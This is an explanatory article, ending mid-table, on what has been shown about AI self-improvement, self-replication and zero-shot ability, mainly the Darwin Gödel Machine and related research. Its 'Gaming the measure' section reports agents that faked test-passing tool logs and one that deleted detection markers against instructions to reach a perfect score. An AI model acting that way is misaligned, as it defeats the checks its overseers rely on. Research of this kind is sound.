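# Self-design, self-replication and zero-shot learning in current AI systems: what has been demonstrated

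## What would each of the three claims have to show?

People often attribute self-design, self-replication and zero-shot learning to current artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Self-design means that a system improves itself or builds its successor. Self-replication means that it produces a separate running copy of itself. Zero-shot learning means that it carries out a task without first seeing worked examples. Each term covers a wide range, from things ordinary software has done for decades to things that would make AI systems much harder to control. Much of the disagreement over whether "AI can already do this" comes from people having different ends of the range in mind.

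### Models, weights and agents

Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model contains a network of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit is connected to the next (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random, and a training program adjusts them. The program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). The program then compares this prediction with the word that actually follows and shifts the weights slightly to make that word more probable.

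The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after "The capital of France is", the error is about 1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.7. In pre-training, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they adjust the same weights further, using examples of good answers, or rewards for outputs that people approve of or that pass automatic checks.

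After that, the weights normally stay fixed. A conversation does not change them, and when a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, another program has usually added notes from it to the prompt. The weights are stored as files, and copying the model means copying those files. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep the files on their own servers and let customers send text and get text back.

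A model only turns text into text. To act, it needs a harness (often called "scaffolding"), a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Suppose a user asks which file in a folder is the largest. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a command as text. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which outputs either another command or an answer. The harness also controls whether the model is prompted again or the process stops, as the software company Modular notes in its documentation, *Agent harnesses*.

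An agent is a model and a harness that together carry out a task in several steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in their literature survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, also count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once on its own. An agent can therefore change a great deal while its model stays frozen, meaning that none of the model's weights change.

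A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this discrepancy the evaluation gap.

### Self-design

From weak to strong, a claim of self-design can mean that an AI system

- writes code for a project that people lead;
- edits its own harness, for instance its instructions, its tools or the way it stores notes, while the model stays frozen;
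- changes its own weights, for instance by writing training examples and running a training program on them;
- produces a better successor, a new model or agent, with no human involved.

Many people would not call code-writing self-design. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes some observers who find AI tools in a human-led workflow about as remarkable as using a spreadsheet instead of paper. Other observers see the same practice as the early stages of a feedback loop.

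Some authors count editing the harness as full self-design, even when the weights don't change. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), which sets out criteria for "recursive self-design", does not require a system to rewrite its weights, on the grounds that much of an agent's performance depends on the code that handles its tools, searches and checks. The criteria do require that an AI-driven process, rather than chance or a human programmer, propose the changes, and that later rounds can start from the changed versions. This kind of improvement presumably has a limit, since the underlying model stays the same.

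The list above mixes how much of the system changes with how little people do, though the two can vary independently. An agent might rewrite its harness overnight with nobody watching, or retrain its weights while an engineer approves every step. Chen and colleagues keep the two separate and grade human involvement by who validates the improvement. A person may review each change; an automatic signal may judge the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment; or the system may generate, validate and apply its own improvements without human review.

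Someone or something must also decide what counts as "better". An agent that raises its score on a fixed set of programming tests has improved on those tests, but may have got worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues use the term "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed, external measure, and contrast it with an open-ended process in which the system also changes the measure. Practical systems rely on tests, but Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design described in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), has a far stricter standard. It may rewrite any part of its own code only after formally proving that the change is beneficial.

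Recursive self-improvement goes beyond a single better successor to a loop in which each improved system is better at producing the next improvement. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* recounts that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later tied the term to growth in the capacity to improve, rather than in performance on tasks. A chess program that trains itself to play better would not meet this definition, because it gets no better at designing chess programs.

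Even in a real self-improvement loop, the gains can shrink with each round. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some scale of research ability, and every later round adds r times the gain of the round before. With r = 0.5 the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. With r = 1.2 they are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Each improvement leads to another in both cases, but the process accelerates only if r is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds a fuller model around what it calls a recursive reproduction number. In that model the threshold is a property of the whole research system, which may include human researchers, computers and evaluation procedures, and does not correspond to any particular level of machine intelligence.

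Authors differ on whether people may take part in the process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the developer of the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows recursive improvement to run through agents, people and automated evaluators together. It treats autonomous improvement as a possible, stronger form that requires specifying how much people do and where. On the broader reading, "self" adds little to the meaning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the word as purely structural, meaning only that the process acts on itself.

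The same case can meet one definition and fail another. A laboratory whose human staff improve their models faster with each model they build might meet the broad definition but would not meet Anthropic's. A system that built one successor entirely on its own would meet Anthropic's wording even if the successor were no better at AI research than the original and no loop had started.

### Self-replication

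At the weak end, an AI system has copied some files. At the strong end, its copies survive and spread with no help from anyone. The steps between are easy to run together:

- copying its own weights to another place;
- starting the copy, so that a second model answers prompts and a second harness lets it act;
- getting a copy to run on a machine that nobody prepared for it, and keeping it running there;
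- obtaining the money, accounts and computers for further copies, and coping with new obstacles, including people who try to shut the copies down.

Running a copied model takes more than storing its files. Those 140 gigabytes fit on an ordinary disk, but to run the model at a useful speed, a machine normally has to hold them in the memory of chips that can do the arithmetic quickly. It also needs the right software to load them.

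It also matters which files the agent copied. With a closed model, the harness may run on a user's laptop while the weights sit on the developer's servers. If the agent copies its harness to a second laptop, both harnesses call the same model, and both stop working when the developer switches it off. For self-replication in the full sense, the agent needs access to its own weights. This is easy to arrange with an open-weight model, since anyone can download the files and put them on the machine where the agent works.

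Researchers call the strong form of self-replication "autonomous replication and adaptation". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the capabilities relevant to a loss of human control. One of the steps the report mentions is passing an identity check to rent computers from a cloud provider, which doesn't involve copying files.

### Zero-shot ability

A "zero-shot" prompt contains no worked examples of the task. A request to translate "good morning" into Welsh is zero-shot. If the user first gives three English sentences with their Welsh translations, the prompt is few-shot. The word "learning" is slightly misleading here, because the model's weights don't change while it answers.

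That definition does not restrict what the training data can contain. A model trained on a million pairs of English and Welsh sentences can still be given a zero-shot prompt to translate between the two languages. The weakest claim is therefore only that a model succeeded without examples in the prompt. A stronger claim is that the test question was also absent from the training data. When the training data includes test items or examples of the tested task, researchers call this contamination, and it can inflate scores. A still stronger claim is that the training data contained no near-copies of the question with the names and numbers changed. The strongest claim is that the model succeeded at a kind of task of which its training data contained no examples.

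A specific problem can be new to a model even when the kind of task is not. If a model is asked to multiply two random twelve-digit numbers, it has almost certainly never seen that exact problem, but worked multiplications are common on the internet. A model can also be given the grammar of an invented language in its prompt and asked for a translation. The language is new, but a sceptic could say that the model has had plenty of practice at applying the rules of a grammar book. Whether a kind of task is absent from training depends on how finely one divides tasks into kinds, and there doesn't seem to be an agreed way of doing that.

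Showing that something was absent from the training data requires knowing what the data contained, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers' transparency about training data as limited and inconsistent. Even developers who publish a model's weights can keep its training data private.

### Four questions for any demonstration

A headline rarely makes clear how strong a claim a demonstration supports. It helps to ask who set the goal, what humans supplied, whether the system completed the whole chain of steps, and whether the setting resembled the real world.

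Suppose an engineer runs an agent on a computer with two disks, one of which has a folder containing the weights of the agent's own model. She tells the agent to copy the folder to the second disk. The agent runs a copy command, compares the sizes of the two folders and reports that it has finished. Has an AI system replicated itself?

The engineer set the goal and more or less supplied the method too, so copying a named folder is a beginner's task by Anthropic's account of how its staff's work changes with experience. In that account, a beginner gets a specific fault to fix, a more experienced engineer gets a goal and works out the approach, and the most senior people decide which problems deserve attention.

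Who set the goal also determines whether a demonstration is evidence of capability or of propensity. Capability is what a system can do, and how well, under given conditions, while propensity is what it tends to do unasked. The agent demonstrated that it can follow a simple instruction about files, which is a capability, but this doesn't show whether it would ever copy its weights unprompted. To find that out, researchers would have to give it an unrelated job, leave the folder accessible and observe many runs. Even then, they would have to check how much the wording of the job had influenced its behavior. An agent could also have the propensity without the capability, and repeatedly try to copy itself and fail.

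In this case, humans supplied the computer, both disks, a harness that can run commands, permission to write to the second disk, and the location of the weights. This help removes most of the difficulty of self-replication. In self-design, the human help that readers overlook is often the test used to decide which changes to keep, and in zero-shot work it is the training data.

The agent did not complete the chain, because it never started the copied model and left its harness where it was. An end-to-end test, in which a system has to complete every step in one run, is much harder to pass than separate tests of each step. If an agent succeeds at each of five independent steps 90% of the time, it completes all five in about 59% of its attempts (0.9⁵). With twenty such steps, the figure is about 12%. Real steps are seldom independent, since an agent may notice a mistake and go back, or an early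 mistake may ruin everything after it.

Both disks are in one machine, with no password between them, no bill to pay and nobody trying to stop the transfer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* characterises an AI system's deployment environment by how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access and what it is permitted to do. Here the engineer had granted exactly the access and permissions the job needed.

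This case is therefore at the lowest level of self-replication, along with a nightly backup script, which would have copied the same folder. It would be different if she had asked the agent only to keep a service available, then found a second copy of the model answering requests on a rented server she didn't know about.

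## Can an AI agent improve itself by rewriting its own code?

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which dates from 2003, is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. As Schmidhuber describes it in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), the program starts with axioms (statements it can use in proofs without proving them) that describe the hardware, its own code and whatever the designers know about the environment. Its goal is written as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A component called the proof searcher generates proofs paired with new code until it finds a valid proof that the new code would raise utility. The machine then makes the change, even if that means removing the proof searcher.

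In *Goedel Machines*, a fuller treatment, Schmidhuber proves that such rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits Gödel's theorems place on what a formal system can prove. The machine would therefore not make a helpful change if it couldn't prove the benefit.

Requiring proof that a change will help rules out nearly every change to an agent built on a language model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such a proof is impossible without restrictive assumptions. Their example is giving an agent more tools. A tool for running tests may help one agent and confuse another, depending on the model's training and the task. A proof would have to derive, from billions of weights, how the model will behave on tasks that nobody has listed yet. Instead of requiring a proof, Zhang and colleagues make the change and score the new version on a benchmark.

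### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents that all use frozen models and differ only in their harnesses, which are Python code. The archive begins with one agent, which the researchers kept simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. This first agent has a tool for running commands and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files.

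The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults that users reported in real Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and the report, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. (A later section covers the benchmark's flaws.) The other benchmark, Polyglot, has 225 smaller exercises in six programming languages.

A round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. Each agent gets a weight that rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has:

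weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + offspring)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a selection weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solves only 20% and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.05, so it is about half as likely to be selected as the 50% agent with four offspring. Weak agents remain eligible because one of them may contain an idea that proves useful several edits later.

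Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. The researchers prompt o1 to propose one general improvement, written like a fault report. The parent then receives this report as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.

The system tests each new agent on 10 tasks first, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the system tests an agent on another 140 tasks if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. Any agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the rest, about half of all new agents on SWE-bench.

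### What 80 rounds gained

After 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. The search therefore produced an agent that roughly matched one built by human engineers.

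The successful edits were the kind a competent programmer might make. Some let the editor show a range of lines and replace one passage instead of a whole file. Others made the harness reject an answer that was empty or changed only test files, and try again. Later versions made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50 tasks used during the search.

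| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The most important test of the self-improvement claim is the version in which the starting agent makes all the edits. Improvements could not feed back into later edits in that version, but the SWE-bench score still rose from 20% to 39%. About 19 points of the full method's 30-point gain therefore seem to require only a fixed program searching through variants of another program. The remaining 11 points are evidence that better agents also make better edits. This is consistent with the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full method and 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit.

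The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the full run cost more than twice as much as this version, which cost about $10,000. But three repeats of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point gap there is probably not due to chance.

Transfer to other models was mixed. The best SWE-bench agent had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. On Polyglot, the benefit almost vanished. The agent that had developed with o3-mini scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent, and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues interpret the Polyglot results, too, as a sign that the gains carry over between models, which seems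 generous for differences of just over one point.

Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the unmodified starting agent's Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly higher than the score reached after 80 rounds of self-modification.

### Gaming the measure

Agents with higher scores are more likely to have offspring, so an edit that raises the score without improving the agent can spread. Zhang and colleagues ran into this in a side experiment on made-up tool use, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without having called the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which took part in the research, gives the example of a fake log in which all the tests passed. The log then became part of the agent's context, and the agent carried on as if the tests had run.

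The researchers set the system to reduce fabricated tool use. The harness added markers to the log whenever a tool call really took place. A scoring program then checked whether the model's own text contained those markers, which would mean that the model was imitating a call. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached the perfect score of 2.0, after only two edits in its line of descent. It had removed the code that added the markers, against explicit instructions, so there were none for the scoring program to detect. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Its line had tried remedies such as deleting reported tool output when no tool had run.

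Agents gamed the score more often when they could see the scoring code, which was hidden from them in this experiment. The researchers caught the cheat because the archive keeps every edit. Reading a few hundred small edits is practical, but it presumably gets harder as the harness grows.

### Choosing agents by their descendants

The version that always edits the highest-scoring agent imitates an earlier system, described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025). In that system, the best agent so far read the archive, chose an improvement and made it. Half of an agent's rating came from its accuracy, a quarter from its cost and a quarter from its speed. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total, the agent's success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the first agent could only overwrite whole files, and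 better editing tools were among the early gains.

The SWE-bench score was 44% in round 12, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. Some of this variation is probably real, because an edit can break the agent, but chance alone gives a score on 50 tasks a standard error of about seven points.

Both systems are built on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming tasks will also produce good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested this by comparing the measure used to rate each agent in a finished run with the best score that any of its descendants reached. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. An agent's own score is thus a weak predictor of how well its descendants will do.

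The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The rating is the clade's total number of tests passed divided by its total number taken. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two offspring pass 4 and 3 of 10. Agent B passes 4 of 10, and its two offspring pass 6 and 7 of 10. A outscores B by 60% to 40%, but B's clade has the higher rating, 17/30 (57%) to 13/30 (43%), so B is more likely to be the next parent.

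The choice is partly random. For each agent, the system draws a number from a range of plausible success rates, then picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wide when the agent's clade has taken few tests and narrow when it has taken many, so an agent with little evidence can occasionally be picked. The system also decides after every test whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one, so it can drop a poorly performing agent early instead of running a whole batch of tests on it.

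The clade rating had a correlation of 0.78 with the descendants' best score on SWE-bench. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant when calculating the rating. The correlation gives more weight to agents that were tested more. Without this weighting, it falls to 0.51, and its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine (0.41) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (0.44) shrinks.

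Starting from the same agent and with a limit of 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7%), the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 (53.3%) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent 30 (50.0%). The Self-Improving Coding Agent got stuck in repeated errors before it had used half its tests. The scores do not establish a ranking, because the standard error is more than six percentage points. The evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine saves computing time is more convincing. It used 517 processor-hours on the 60 tasks, against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot.

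In a longer run, which used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, an agent based on GPT-5 mini improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the winning agent on tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that were not among those 500. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed harness, with the same model. The paper's claim of "human-level" design rests on comparisons like this one, in which the agent beat the human design by about one task out of 207.

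### Larger gains in 2026

Harness edits can still help an agent that is already strong, though often by less. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-agent, which builds new tools for itself while it works on a task, without a separate search beforehand. Another survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), reports that the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.6% to 75.4%.

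*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from August 2026, reports a much larger gain. It keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents but changes what the agent sees before each edit. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at a time. The new system may show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps it tell a recurring weakness from a one-off mistake. Or it may show the agent its own failed attempt beside another agent's attempt at the same task, so that it can adapt whatever the other agent did better.

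With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, the new method raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. The older Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of tests and edits. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new method raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%. The whole Polyglot search took 200 tests and 24 edits, so each agent was tested about eight times on average.

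The harness developed on Polyglot also outperformed the starting harness on benchmarks not used in its development. On a subset of SWE-bench Pro, which has larger and harder projects, it scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting harness. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's harness dropped below its starting score on that subset, to 13.3%, so a gain on one benchmark can come with a loss on another.

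Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited them to few independent runs. Without the comparison between two agents, their system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which lacks both that comparison and the other new kind of evidence, scored 77.9%. Removing one component is unlikely to lower the score more than removing both, so single runs may well differ by several points through luck.

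### How selection inflates the winner's score

Luck does more than blur these comparisons, because a self-improvement loop picks out the agents that have had the most of it. Suppose that an agent's true success rate is 50% and that it takes 200 test tasks. The standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 points. A single agent will usually score between 46% and 54%. Now suppose the loop produces many variants that are all exactly as good as this one, and reports the best score. If their luck is independent, the best of 10 will score about 55% on average and the best of 80 about 59%. The chart of "best score so far" climbs by nine points although no variant is better than the first. With 60 tasks the standard error is about 6.5 points, and the best of 80 equal variants would average about 66%.

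This is selection bias. The example probably overstates it for real systems, because related agents share most of their code and are tested on the same tasks, so their scores tend to move together. Selection bias also can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's main result, a rise from 20% to 50%, because that is more than eight standard errors on 200 tasks and only a few agents reached the 200-task stage. But it could easily explain a lead of three or four points between two methods on 60 tasks.

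Testing the best agent on new tasks removes the bias that comes from picking the highest scorer. Repeating the run doesn't, because each run's top score is inflated by luck in the same way. The Polyglot results come close to such a test, although the full benchmark includes the 50 tasks that guided the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 38.0% on those 50 tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the full benchmark doesn't seem to be harder. The measured gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5, as one would expect if the search had partly selected for luck or for tricks suited to those 50 tasks.

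As a partial safeguard, the Huxley-Gödel Machine picks its final agent by a low percentile of each agent's plausible success rates, which counts against an agent that has done well on only a few tests. For example, an agent that passed 3 out of 3 tests would not beat one that passed 60 out of 100.

In response to the worry about overfitting, Sakana AI says the improvements are general and transfer to other settings. The best evidence is that when Zhang and colleagues ran the agent from the SWE-bench search on Polyglot, it scored 28.9%, compared with the starting agent's 14.2%. Polyglot was not used to choose that agent, so selection bias cannot have inflated this score. The agent from the Polyglot search showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. The improvement on each benchmark therefore seems to be partly general and partly specific to the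 benchmark that guided the search.

When o1 diagnosed a failure on a SWE-bench task, its prompt included the hidden tests for that task, so the answers could have been built into the harness. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. The transfer to Polyglot supports their finding, since answers to SWE-bench tasks would be useless there.

### What the agents could not change

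The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine proposed, wrote and tested changes to their own code without a person approving each one. People supplied nearly everything else, including the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents, the conditions for entering the archive and the prompt that told o1 what a good improvement looks like. The agents could not edit any of these. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the search procedure fixed because their computing budget was limited, and they suggest making it editable in future work.

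*Hyperagents* (2026) partly achieves this. It builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine and combines the part that performs tasks and the part that writes modifications into a single program, which can edit both. It keeps the earlier system's archive and branching search.

"Self-improvement" is also a loose term here, because in some experiments a stronger model improved the harness of a weaker one. In the Polyglot search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited agents that were then tested with o3-mini. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used GPT-5 to edit SWE-bench agents that ran on the cheaper GPT-5 mini.

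The frozen model limits what such edits can achieve. Robeyns and colleagues also tested their agent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found little improvement. The o3-mini model alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, while the starting agent, which could pass questions to o3-mini, averaged 76%. In many runs the harness did nothing more than pass the question on. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added steps interrupted the model's reasoning and worsened the results, and they suggest training the model together with its harness.

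## Can an AI system design or train another model?

The agents described so far rewrote only their harnesses. Improving the model itself means changing its architecture (the number of layers, what each one computes and how they connect), the program that trains it, or the data it trains on. AI systems have worked on all three, though usually on one at a time while people set the other two.

### Searching for an architecture

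In 2016, two Google researchers used one network to design others. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network, the controller, to output a list of choices that describes an image classifier. A program then built that classifier, trained it from scratch and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. The accuracy determined the controller's reward, and the controller's weights moved in the direction

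(R − b) × ∇ log P(design).

Here R is the reward, b is a running average of earlier results, and P(design) is the probability that the controller gave this design. ∇ is the change in weights that raises log P fastest. If a design does better than average, R − b is positive and the update makes similar choices more likely; otherwise, it makes them less likely. The reward was accuracy cubed, so differences between good designs counted for more. Going from 50% to 55% accuracy adds 0.04 to the reward, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.13.

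For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), with four options for each. That makes 64 combinations per layer and about 10²⁷ for a 15-layer network, not counting the ways to connect the layers. The search trained 12,800 designs, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Zoph and Le had already set the available layer types, the schedule for adding layers during the search, the training method for each design, and the goal, which was accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After the search, they tuned the training settings of the winning design. It misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.46% for the best human-designed network in their comparison.

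A year later, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, gave the controller a narrower job. The researchers fixed the overall layout by hand as a stack of repeated building blocks called cells, and the controller designed the inside of two kinds of cell. This took 50 choices, some of them from a list of 13 operations that the researchers had collected from published networks. The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days. The 2016 search had taken 28 days according to this paper, but two weeks according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey.

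The researchers stacked copies of the winning cells into a larger network, called NASNet, and trained it on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. It classified 82.7% of the test images correctly, about 1.2 points more than the best published human design, while using 28% less computation. It also improved on earlier results at locating objects in pictures, but both tasks involved only images.

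When Zoph and colleagues replaced the controller's choices with random ones from the same set of options, the results on CIFAR-10 were only slightly worse. Much of the credit therefore seems to belong to the people who chose those options. NASNet also couldn't design a successor, because it could classify photographs but not design networks.

### Speeding up the training program

AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches through computer programs instead of a fixed menu of options. A person first supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator that scores each new version, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. Google's Gemini models then propose changes to the better programs found so far. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the process to natural selection. The search resembles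 the Darwin Gödel Machine's, except that AlphaEvolve edits a program somebody wants improved, not its own harness.

One such program was a kernel, a low-level routine, that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the multiplication into smaller pieces. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this made the kernel 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. A 23% speed-up cuts the kernel's running time by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23), so a total saving of 1% implies that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time. Even an instantaneous kernel would have saved only that 5%, and larger savings would have to come from other parts of the training.

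Google DeepMind also reports a speed-up of as much as 32.5% in an implementation of FlashAttention, a routine that language models use to relate the words of their input to one another. Google Cloud adds that better task scheduling in data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. These are all the company's own figures.

In the Gemini case, a model helped produce its successors. But the faster kernel computes the same matrix product as the old one, so it shortened the successor's training and would have made the successor better only if Google spent the saved time on more training.

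### Writing the training data

Developers increasingly use existing models to write some of the text that later models learn from, including pre-training text and sets of example instructions with answers. In other methods, a model grades answers and its grades serve as rewards in post-training. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues note in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) that these grading methods rely on answers often being easier to judge than to produce. They add that a model supplying its own rewards is limited because it can't reliably reward what it can't recognise as good. People usually decide what text or grades to ask the model for and how to use them.

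Zweiger and colleagues tried to make a model better at writing its own training data. They gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B a short factual passage, and it wrote a list of the passage's implications. A fixed program then fine-tuned the model on the passage and the list, which means it trained the existing weights a little further. Finally, the updated model answered questions about the passage without being shown it again.

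The researchers used these answers to find out which lists worked. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five lists, and the researchers fine-tuned three separate copies of the model on each list to reduce the effect of chance. They kept the best list for each passage and trained the model to write more lists like those. They did two rounds of this, each with 750 fine-tuning runs. The table gives accuracy on 974 questions about 200 new passages, first with a separate update for each passage and then with one update on all 200.

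| Text used for the update | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the trained model's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Learning which lists work thus added about seven points with single passages and three with 200. Zweiger and colleagues emphasise that the small model's lists beat those of GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model. With single passages the lead is only 0.7 points, effectively a tie because each score has a standard error of about 1.6. The 4.4-point lead with 200 passages is more convincing.

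A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A model with one billion weights chose from a menu of ways to create more examples, such as rotating or flipping the grids, and picked training settings such as the number of passes over the data. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time at first and 72.5% of the time after it had learned which ones worked.

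The 72.5% is the success rate on eight ARC puzzles, not on ARC as a whole. With five attempts at each puzzle, the score rose from 8 to 29 out of 40. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and settings chosen by people solved all of them.

The method had no safeguard against forgetting. When the researchers updated one model on a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. The method also needed questions with known answers for each passage, which most text lacks. The model designed its training text or, for the puzzles, its training settings, and it got better at recalling particular passages or solving particular puzzles. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a model could in principle write any code to update itself. Both studies let the model choose only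 data and settings, and kept the update procedure fixed.

### Post-training a model from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves far more to the AI system. It gives an agent a small base model (one that has completed only pre-training), a benchmark to improve on, one GPU and ten hours. It provides no training data or starter code, so the agent has to find data online, write the training program, fix its own errors and submit the new weights. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, nobody may step in during the run.

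Rank and colleagues used 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks. They compared the results with those of the official versions of the same models, which the developers' staff had post-trained. The best agent in their March 2026 paper was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with the Claude Code harness.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model, few-shot | Trained by best agent | Official version |
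|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
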